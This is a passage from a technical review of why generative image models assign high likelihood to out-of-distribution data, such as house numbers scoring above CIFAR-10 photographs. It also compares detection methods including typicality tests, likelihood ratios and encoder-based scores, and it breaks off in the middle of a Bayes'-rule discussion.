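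A Glow model trained on celebrity faces also scored house numbers higher than faces, and one trained on ImageNet photographs scored both house numbers and CIFAR-10 images higher than its own training images. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, a model that generates an image one value at a time, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, reproduced the result for CIFAR-10 and for faces.

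The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a model trained on digits gives clothing a lower likelihood than digits.

A common way to measure this is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random image from the training source has a higher likelihood than a random outside image. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means outside images nearly always have the higher likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports values of 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model, both trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. For models trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the values were 0.987 and 0.996.

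Only some images unlike the training data get high likelihoods. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that a variational autoencoder trained on clothing images had an AUROC of 0.165 for digits, but at least 0.998 for house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and random noise.

### When does an outside source score higher?

Let p be the model's distribution and q the distribution of some outside source. The average log-likelihood that the model gives to the outside source splits into two parts:

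E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log (q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

Here E_q is the average over samples from q. The first part is minus the source's own entropy, and the second is minus its KL divergence from the model. For the model's own samples, q is the same as p, so the KL divergence is zero and the average is −H(p). The outside source therefore scores higher on average than the model's own samples when

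H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this identity to explain the result for house numbers. A source can differ greatly from the model and still score higher if its entropy is low enough. Because KL divergence is never negative, a source with more entropy than the model cannot score higher on average. If photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than house numbers, this explains why swapping the collections removes the effect.

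Two Gaussians show how the terms trade off. Let p be Gaussian noise in d dimensions with standard deviation 1, and let q have the same centre but a smaller standard deviation s. Then

H(p) − H(q) = −d · ln s

KL(q‖p) = (d/2) · (s² − 1 − 2 ln s)

Suppose the model is a d-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every dimension, and q is a narrower Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation s. On average, the model gives samples from q a higher log-likelihood than its own samples. The gap is the model's entropy minus q's entropy, minus the KL divergence of q from the model, which comes to d(1 − s²)/2 nats. With 3,072 dimensions and s = 0.5, the entropy of q is 2,129 nats lower than the model's and the KL divergence is 977 nats, so samples from q score 1,152 nats higher on average. If the narrow Gaussian is the model instead, samples from the wide one score 4,608 nats lower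 on average than the model's own.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that outside samples can score higher than model samples almost every time, not just on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random outside sample scores higher than a random model sample with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gap between their scores. For these Gaussians, that probability is more than 99.8%.

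The identity also implies that a model's average score on real images, in bits per value, can't be lower than the entropy of their source. The model trained on house numbers averages 2.057 bits per value on them, so their entropy is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 model averages 2.389 bits on the same images, so the KL divergence of house numbers from that model is at least 0.33 bits per value, or about 1,020 bits per image. House numbers are very different from what the CIFAR-10 model produces, but their entropy is low enough that the model still gives them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

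However, the identity doesn't explain why the KL divergence is as small as it is. If the model gave house numbers a density of zero, the divergence would be infinite and their average log-likelihood would be minus infinity, no matter how low their entropy was. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that model errors may be part of the explanation.

### The role of variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had already given an approximate account along similar lines. They approximated the model's log-density near a point x₀ using its slope and curvature there. If the training source p* and the outside source q both have their mean at x₀, the slope terms cancel and

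E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ½ · Tr[C · (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, each Σ is a source's covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the density curves downwards in every direction, a source that varies less around the mean tends to score higher. For the two Gaussians, the formula is exact.

To apply the formula to images, the team used a version of Glow that changes volume by the same amount for every image, with Gaussian starting noise, and ignored correlations between pixels. The formula then depends only on the variance in each colour channel, with non-negative weights. Summed over pixels, the variances were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because house numbers have lower variance in every channel, they should score higher whatever the model's parameters, which fits the failure of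 averaging several models. The formula also implies that greyer images should score higher, and the team confirmed this for both collections.

The analysis assumes that the two collections have the same mean, but their average brightness differs by up to 38 levels out of 256 at some positions. Its approximation is also accurate only near x₀, and real images lie far from their mean. Ignoring correlations between pixels is the most serious simplification. A smooth gradient and television static can have the same variance at each pixel, but a model that predicts pixels from their neighbours will give the gradient a far higher likelihood.

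### Why does the model never generate these images?

A model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than the photographs it does generate. There are far fewer house numbers than photographs, so their total probability can be tiny even if each one is relatively probable, as with sixteen heads.

The measured scores give a rough estimate of the probability that the CIFAR-10 model generates a house number. With an entropy of at most 2.057 bits per value, there are at most about 2^6,319 typical house-number images. The model gives each a probability of about 2^-7,339, so together they have a probability of about 2^-1,020, or 10^-307. The exponent is only a guide, because this calculation gives every house number the average score and real images' scores vary widely. But a model could overestimate the probability of house numbers by hundreds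 of orders of magnitude without ever generating one.

The Gaussian example can be calculated without this simplification. Samples lie about 28 units from the centre for the narrow Gaussian and about 55 for the wide one. The wide Gaussian produces a point within 28 units of the centre less than once in 10^424 draws.

### Simple images and plain backgrounds

Entropy is a property of a source of images, but a model assigns a likelihood to each image. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argued that an image's complexity largely determines its likelihood. They used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to score 12 collections of images. Images of a single colour had the highest average likelihood, followed by three collections of greyscale images with large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest,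 and traffic signs and a varied collection of photographs were next lowest, in that order.

The team estimated each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 with every compression program they used. A general compression program contains no information specific to animals or vehicles, so most of the variation in likelihood across these collections must come from properties that many kinds of images share.

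Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they divided random noise images into blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. Likelihood rose steadily with block size. However, averaging also makes an image greyer. Averaging over two-by-two-pixel blocks cuts the variance to a quarter, so the test can't separate the effect of complexity from that of variance.

Complexity explains the ranking of the collections, the high scores of blank images and the effect of swapping, but it doesn't explain why the same images can score high under one model and low under another. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow and a diffusion model on images of clothing and tested both on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The AUROC was 0.085 for the flow and 0.952 for the diffusion model. Both tests used the same characters, so the difference must come from the models.

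Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the emphasis on backgrounds. They treat an input as a background x_B and a meaningful part x_S. If the two are independent, then

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

and the background can dominate the sum. Suppose each background pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode. A digit with 634 background pixels and 150 stroke pixels at 8 bits each takes about 1,263 bits. A shirt with 384 background pixels and 400 pixels of fabric at 5 bits each takes about 2,038 bits. The model predicts fabric better than pen strokes, as it should after training on clothing, but still gives the digit a much higher likelihood.

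The team's main evidence comes from a model trained on DNA sequences from known bacteria. They tested whether its likelihoods could distinguish these bacteria from ones discovered later. The AUROC was 0.626, only a little better than guessing. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its proportion of the bases G and C. This proportion ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and often doesn't distinguish a new species from a known one, so a new species could get a high likelihood just by having a favourable proportion.

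The DNA result shows that irrelevant statistics can outweigh relevant ones outside images too. But the DNA likelihoods were only uninformative, whereas house numbers get higher likelihoods than the training data. For that to happen, the outside source must also have a more predictable background than the training source. The assumption that objects and backgrounds are independent is also unrealistic for photographs, where boats usually appear with water.

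### What flows learn about pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the models. Many flows consist of *coupling layers*, each of which leaves part of the image, x_A, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, x_B:

new x_B = (x_B + t(x_A)) · e^(s(x_A))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. Each layer adds the sum of the scales to the log-density, so training favours large scales. But a large scale would push the result into the low-density region far from the centre of the Gaussian, unless x_B + t is close to zero. The network therefore gets a high likelihood by predicting x_B accurately from x_A.

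In a common design, x_A and x_B alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothing predicts pixels just as well for handwritten digits, which were not in its training data. The scales were largest in areas of uniform colour, where prediction is easiest.

They then stopped the flow from using neighbouring pixels by making it predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted badly, as expected. But the later layers predicted their half almost perfectly, even for digits, though the flow had been trained only on clothing. It couldn't have learned from clothing how to infer the top of a digit from the bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the next layer then recovered.

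Forcing the network's calculations through a narrow layer of 10 to 100 numbers blocked these shortcuts. A flow trained on images of clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. The same change narrowed the gap for a flow trained on faces, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

The team also trained flows on 1,792 features per image from a network trained to recognise objects. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers separated those images almost perfectly from the other collections. A flow trained on the features of CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 73% against house numbers. The number of features is more than half the number of colour values in the original images, so the lower dimension probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the network that produced the features was trained on other photographs, so the flow used information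 that a model trained only on CIFAR-10 wouldn't have.

This account explains why a model assigns high likelihood to images outside its training data, especially smooth ones. The details about coupling layers don't apply to PixelCNN or variational autoencoders, which have no such layers, although those models could also learn to rely on neighbouring pixels.

### Would a perfect model do the same?

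Some researchers thought that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give images of house numbers a high density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) started from the observation that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may not coincide. On this view, an image of a house number can have a high density and still be atypical, just as all heads is the most likely result of many flips of a coin biased towards heads but not a typical one.

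In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute these high likelihoods to errors in the model instead. They argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, even with unlimited samples, whereas a coin can land heads every time. If so, a perfect model would give such images a density of zero. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested.

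They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary way to decide what belongs to a distribution. Suppose we take the typical set for 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four, remove the sequence of 750 heads followed by 250 tails, and add the all-heads sequence. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable. So a set that includes the all-heads sequence is at least as good as the typical set by the standard of being small and containing nearly all the probability.

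Zhang and colleagues also object that if the two sources overlap at all, no test can separate them perfectly, which they find implausible for images of animals and house numbers. This objection is weaker because the error rate could be negligible. For example, the wide and narrow Gaussians overlap everywhere, but distance from the centre separates their samples almost without error.

Zhang and colleagues show that a very small error in a model can give high likelihood to inputs unlike its training data, just as a few bad translations were enough in the analysis by Yoshida and colleagues. Suppose the true source produces a million images with equal probability. If the model wrongly moves 0.01% of the probability to 100 images the source never produces, each of them becomes slightly more probable than each real image. The average log-likelihood of real images falls by only 0.0001 nats, so correcting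 the error would barely improve the training objective.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density can match it on every training image and be arbitrarily high on any chosen finite set of outside images. To construct it, they keep the original density in tiny regions around the training images and move all the remaining probability to tiny regions around the outside ones. The resulting model would fail on new images from the training source, so testing it on held-out data would reveal the problem. The smaller error that Zhang and colleagues describe would be much harder to notice.

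Two experiments support the view that the error is avoidable. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one collection of images and lower that of another, and the flows could then separate the two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a version of PixelCNN and found that the likelihood of the first collection could stay high. Models that assign similar likelihoods to the first collection can therefore assign very different likelihoods to images of house numbers, and ordinary training happens to find models that assign those images high likelihoods.

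Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raise a separate problem in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Expressing data in different coordinates changes its density, so even a perfect model's density can rank an anomaly above a normal input. Zhang and colleagues reply that an image with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. The choice of coordinates also can't explain the results for PixelCNN, because it gives probabilities to discrete pixel values.

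### Thin regions with high density

Kamkari and colleagues explain the effect through the number of directions in which images can vary. Real images occupy thin regions of the space of all possible images, and simple images can vary in fewer directions than complex ones.

One example is a three-dimensional model with two parts, a thin sheet where the training data lie and a thread where outside data lie. The sheet has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller one, ε, in the third. The thread has a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model gives the thread a tiny total probability, δ, but the thread has a higher peak density than the sheet when ε is less than about σδ. If σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, but only about one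 sample in a million comes from the thread.

This also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. If the outside data occupied more dimensions than the training data, giving them a high density would use up a lot of probability, so the model would generate them. As the account predicts, the team found that under a flow trained on clothing, digits had a higher likelihood than clothing but could vary in fewer directions.

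Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, partly because a flow trained on images of clothing gives higher likelihoods to images of digits than to its own samples. The flow is by definition a perfect model of the distribution its samples come from, so a perfect model of some distribution can show the effect. But the flow's distribution is not the real distribution of clothing images, and the result doesn't show whether the real distribution gives digits any density.

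The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the training and outside sources don't overlap, so a high density on outside images is an error. They argue that the error can be confined to a region so thin that the model is otherwise good, and they rely on Kirichenko and colleagues to explain why that region contains images of house numbers in particular. The most plausible account therefore combines a model error with the region's geometry, which lets the error persist through training.

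### A test on tables of data

Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) examined 47 tabular datasets, in which each record is a list of measurements or categories. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal records in each dataset, then tested whether the other half scored higher than the anomalies.

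The flow's AUROC averaged 0.86, the best of 14 methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one collection, where it was 0.47 and eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5. Kim and colleagues count a reversal only if most other methods do better and every one that does is ahead by a clear margin. No collection met that standard. The standard is strict, since a single method with a tiny lead rules out a reversal, but no method beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any collection.

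Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. When features are independent, both terms of the identity add up across them, so the average gap between two sources can grow in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation in scores grows only with its square root. For example, a sample from a Gaussian 10% narrower than the model scores higher than one of the model's own samples about 63% of the time in 10 dimensions, but almost always in 3,072.

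To test this, they converted images into roughly independent components, kept different numbers of them, and trained a flow on the result. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Outside source | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Using fewer dimensions weakened the effect but didn't reverse it, so high dimensionality seems to amplify a difference that has another cause. House numbers still scored higher even though the components have no neighbours on a grid and the flow used a network with no built-in preference for nearby values. This suggests that the effect doesn't require local pixel prediction.

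The other proposed reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each collection effectively occupies. The estimate was at most 2% of the number of pixel or colour values for four image collections, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for four of the tables. This fits the thin-region account, since a table that fills much of its space leaves less room for thin regions. But for CIFAR-10 features from a recognition network, the proportion was only about 4% (23 out of 512), and the flow still detected anomalies among them with an AUROC of 0.95.

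Model error alone doesn't easily explain why the effect is rare in tables, because flows make errors on tables too. The rarity fits the accounts based on smooth backgrounds and neighbouring pixels, which tables lack. Another possible explanation is that anomalies in tables, such as faults and frauds, are more varied than normal records. If their entropy is higher than the model's, the identity implies that they will score lower on average in any number of dimensions.

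## Can a likelihood be turned into a reliable test for anomalous inputs?

A classifier trained on known bacteria assigns every DNA sequence to one of them, even if the sequence comes from an uncatalogued species. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier used to diagnose infections would often need to abstain. A generator that discards its own strange outputs has a similar problem. Both need a detector, a score with a threshold that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

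Raw likelihood is a poor score for detecting anomalous inputs because models often assign high likelihood to simple images from outside the training data. Researchers have proposed several corrections and usually compare them by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### The typicality test

If some outside images have unusually high likelihoods, a detector can reject scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test for a batch of M inputs, based on the statistic

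|(1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H|

where H is the model's entropy. Inputs from the training source should have an average score close to H, so the test flags the batch if the difference is large.

The entropy of a neural network's distribution has no formula, so the team estimated it with the average score of the training data. This estimate detected outside images much better than an average over the model's own samples. They then drew many batches from held-out images from the training source and set the threshold at the value that 99% of those batches stayed below.

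Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose outside images score one standard deviation higher than training images on average, with the same spread. A test with 1% false alarms then catches 6% of single outside images, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25.

The table gives the share of outside batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in different typefaces.

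| Trained on | Outside source | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test fails when anomalous inputs have likelihoods similar to those of normal ones. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches, whatever the batch size. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average score closer to the entropy than new faces did, so no threshold could flag the photographs without also flagging the faces.

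A system that must judge inputs one at a time can't use batches. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, applied the test to single images, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.790 for house numbers but only 0.421 for celebrity faces, which is worse than guessing. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very detailed photographs, so its likelihoods vary widely, while the faces' likelihoods cluster more tightly. The test therefore tends to rate faces as more typical of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own photographs.

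Fitting the training data better doesn't necessarily solve this. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) built a diffusion model that gave new CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than any earlier model they compared it with, as reported in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*. With this model, the single-image test reached an AUROC of 0.74 for house numbers.

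### Subtracting a background score

Another repair removes the part of the likelihood that comes from general properties such as smoothness. Ren and colleagues train a second model, p₀, on a corrupted copy of the training data, usually with 10% to 20% of the pixels or DNA letters replaced at random. The corruption destroys meaningful patterns but leaves much of the background intact. The detector's score is then

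log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution to the score cancels in the subtraction. In the earlier example, a model trained on clothing encoded a digit in 1,263 bits and a shirt in 2,038. Suppose a background model matches the clothing model on blank pixels and pen strokes but uses 7 bits instead of 5 for each pixel of fabric. It encodes the digit in 1,263 bits and the shirt in 2,838. The clothing model is 800 bits better on the shirt and no better on the digit, so the shirt now has the higher score.

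The method raised the AUROC on the DNA sequences from 0.626 to 0.755. The amount of corruption has to be tuned, which the team did using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 before testing on later discoveries. They also describe tuning it with simulated anomalous inputs when no real ones are available.

Serrà and colleagues proposed a similar correction that replaces the background model with a compression program. It compares the number of bits the generative model uses to encode an image with the size of the compressed image file. This takes little computation for images, but other kinds of data may have no suitable compression program.

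The correction can also make detection worse. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.729 for a model trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10, although it raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782 when the datasets were swapped. The greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 photographs had helped to distinguish them from house numbers, and the correction removed much of that difference.

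Results also vary between models. For a flow trained on faces and tested against house numbers, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.077 with the correction. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.80 for the same pair of datasets with a different flow.

### Testing several statistics

A flow computes an image's log-likelihood as the sum of two terms, the log-density of the noise and the correction for the change in volume. The total can be ordinary even if both terms are unusual. *Density-of-states estimation* (DoSE) therefore estimates how common the values of the total and of each term are among training images, then adds the logarithms of these three estimates to get a score.

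Bomatter and colleagues' own method, Signal in the Noise, directly tests the noise that a flow produces from an image. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this noise consists of 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a Gaussian. One test compares the distribution of these numbers with a Gaussian. Another checks for repeating patterns by measuring how unevenly the noise is spread across spatial frequencies. The method converts each result into a percentile among those from held-out training images and uses the higher percentile as the anomaly score.

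These tests can catch oddities that the total likelihood misses. For example, the grey square with one extreme value has a log-density typical of static, but 3,071 of its 3,072 values are identical, so they don't follow a bell curve.

The table compares the methods' AUROC on single images. All results use the same type of flow. Each column heading lists the training collection first, then the outside collection.

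| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.179 | 0.980 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.656 | 0.954 |
| Complexity correction | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0.729 |
| DoSE | 0.802 | 0.432 | 0.776 | 0.984 |
| Signal in the Noise | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Signal in the Noise did best on all four pairs, but its score of 0.671 for faces is still weak. It also did best at detecting CIFAR-10 images altered by blur, snow and 17 other kinds of corruption, with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality.

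The method gives false alarms on some ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves visible flat patches in the noise it produces from them. The reference set lets a user choose the false alarm rate for new images from the training source, but it doesn't limit how many images from other sources the detector misses.

### Can a perfect density guarantee detection?

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model can't guarantee anomaly detection. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data, reversibly re-encoding an input should not change whether it counts as an anomaly. For example, a photograph should not become an anomaly because someone stored the same information in a different format. Density-based detectors violate this principle because re-encoding changes densities.

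Le Lan and Dinh prove that the violation can be as large as one likes. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. There is a reversible re-encoding under which the density of every point x equals s(x). It changes only one coordinate, t, which becomes

new t = ∫₀ᵗ p(u)/s(u) du

where the other coordinates stay fixed. If p is three times s at some point, this stretches the coordinate threefold there, which reduces the density from p to s. One can therefore choose s so that anomalies have the highest density. One can also re-encode the data so that the density is the same everywhere, in which case every input passes the typicality test.

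Le Lan and Dinh prove that density is still not a reliable test for anomalies in coordinates where the data follow a known distribution, such as the Gaussian noise of a flow. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, some reversible transformation swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

To see how, suppose the density is the same everywhere on a disc, and the two points lie on opposite sides of its centre. Rotating the inner part of the disc by half a turn swaps them. If the angle of rotation decreases smoothly to zero at the edge, the transformation is continuous and preserves area, so the density stays uniform. For other distributions, one can transform the data to make the density uniform, swap the points and then transform back.

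This also limits tests on a flow's noise. Two flows could both model the data perfectly and still assign different noise to the same strange image. The success of Signal in the Noise therefore depends on the particular flow that training produces.

The problem can occur in ordinary pixel values too. Le Lan and Dinh made a picture in which almost all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a volume of colour values 1,000 times larger than that of the white pixels, so both have the same density. A perfect density model would therefore flag only the dark grey pixels, though most people would pick out the white ones.

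Le Lan and Dinh suggest using a ratio of two densities. Re-encoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates. But choosing the second density requires a guess about what anomalies look like. Thresholding the density of pixels, as Bishop proposed in 1994, amounts to guessing that anomalies are equally likely to be anywhere in pixel space.

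Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can make a zero density positive. This argument works only if the training source could never produce the outside images. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even slight Gaussian noise in the data would make every image possible. They accept that their proofs don't apply directly to discrete data, though choices such as how to divide text into tokens can also change the probabilities.

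Their proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every encoding, but they do not show that detection fails in any particular encoding. A detector might still work well with a representation suited to the task.

### Using a pretrained encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, which reflect its contents more than its exact pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on such features instead of on images. They took the training features from ImageNet photographs and tested against four other collections.

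The table gives the average AUROC for five encoders, all pretrained on large image collections. It also includes a simpler detector, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images. Neither detector uses category labels for the training images.

| Encoder | Likelihood of features | Distance to training images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
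| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Likelihood can therefore detect anomalous inputs well, but the choice of encoder matters more than the choice between these two scores. With the best encoder, ViT, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted about 23% of anomalous ones on average. Adding category labels raised the AUROC to 0.964 and reduced that share to 17%.

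The encoder also has to suit the kind of data being tested. Ding and colleagues used the method to find tumours in microscope images after training on tumour-free tissue. The AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

Kim and Yoon use an encoder to decide how much noise to add to an image before a flow scores it. Adding noise to a source raises its entropy, which tends to lower its average likelihood. Their method stores the features of the training images, finds the one most similar to the new image, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

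α · (1 − similarity)

where α sets the overall strength. Unfamiliar images therefore get more noise. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992, and it was above 0.92 on all ten pairs of collections that they tested.

But the similarity score alone did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs, and feeding the flow the noise without the image worked about as well as the full method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the encoder, while the flow seems mainly to measure how much noise was added, which the encoder's score determines.

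Kim and Yoon also replaced the similarities with artificial ones that separated the sources less well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Combining these with a flow trained on house numbers gave 0.78 to 0.82, so the flow added information. But that flow's likelihoods had reached at least 0.995 against the same outside collections without added noise.

### Unlikely inputs and outside inputs

An input's probability under the training source is different from the probability that it came from somewhere else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that by Bayes' rule the second depends on the ratio

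p(x | outside) / p(x)

A model of the training source gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between outside and normal data. Suppose normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outside data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by their true density under the normal source gives an AUROC of 0.86, because −2 and 2 rank equally even though 2 is far more likely to come from the outside source. A badly wrong model with a mean far below zero ranks lower values as more normal and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

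Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to an encoder's features for ImageNet photographs, and detection of outside images steadily improved as they made the fit worse. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with DINOv2 features, where diffusion models with better likelihoods were also better detectors. A better fit presumably helps only if it captures differences that matter for detecting the particular outside images.

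What counts as an anomaly also depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, with the cats split evenly among 10 breeds and the dogs among 1,000. A model that learns the frequency of each breed assigns each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed. This difference is irrelevant if the aim is to detect other animals, and a model that learned only the frequencies of "cat" and "dog" would be more useful.

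The typicality test still requires choosing which property to test, because an input can be typical in one respect and not another. For example, almost all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from its centre, so a point at the centre is very unusual in its distance, but the average of its coordinates is exactly the expected value.

Such choices are implicit in an encoder's features. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs. Larger encoders learn more distinctions but still miss some. A simple classifier trained on examples from both sources, using features from the largest version of DINOv2, still had an AUROC below 0.95 on one difficult collection.

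One alternative is to train a classifier with an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the normal categories and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outside inputs but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the normal categories. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result by Zhang and colleagues that no test can beat chance when the source of the outside inputs is completely unspecified.

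These arguments rule out a universal detector, but a detector can still be useful for a known risk. A hospital that knows which scanners and diseases its system might encounter can choose its encoder and test examples accordingly.

### Searching for inputs that pass

All the detection results above come from image or DNA datasets that the researchers chose in advance, so they don't show how a detector performs when an optimiser searches for inputs that pass.

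Searching for strange images that a detector wrongly accepts is a much harder test of the detector than sampling from a generator. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts one strange image in 1,000. If a generator produces a strange image once in 100 draws, one gets through about once in 100,000 draws. But an optimiser that tries a million different strange images at random would find about 1,000 that pass. An optimiser that can follow the gradient of the detector's score should need far fewer attempts.

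The typicality test looks especially easy to defeat because it checks only one number. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. With almost no noise, the house numbers had much higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs. With a standard deviation of about 0.01, for pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly all had lower likelihoods. The average likelihoods must match at some noise level in between, so someone could search for noise that makes a house number pass the typicality test but is too faint for most people to notice.

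Passing several tests at once is harder, but Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test can detect every kind of dependence between the noise values. An optimiser could search for strange images whose noise has the right distribution and frequencies but is unusual in some other way. Encoder-based detectors have a different weakness. An encoder that reduces a photograph to 768 features must give many different images nearly the same features, and some of those images may look nothing like the training data.

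## What does a system produce when it maximises the probability of belonging to a category?

An optimiser can also search for the input with the highest category probability. The result can be unrepresentative even if the classifier makes no errors, and Bayes' rule shows why:

p(c|x) = p(c) · p(x|c) / p(x)

The factor p(c) is the same for every input, so maximising the category probability means maximising the ratio of p(x|c) to p(x). An input can be very rare in the category and still have a high ratio if, like the run with one head and fifteen tails, it is even rarer elsewhere.

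Dividing by the probability of not belonging to the category gives the odds:

p(c|x) / p(not c|x) = [p(c) / p(not c)] · [p(x|c) / p(x|not c)]

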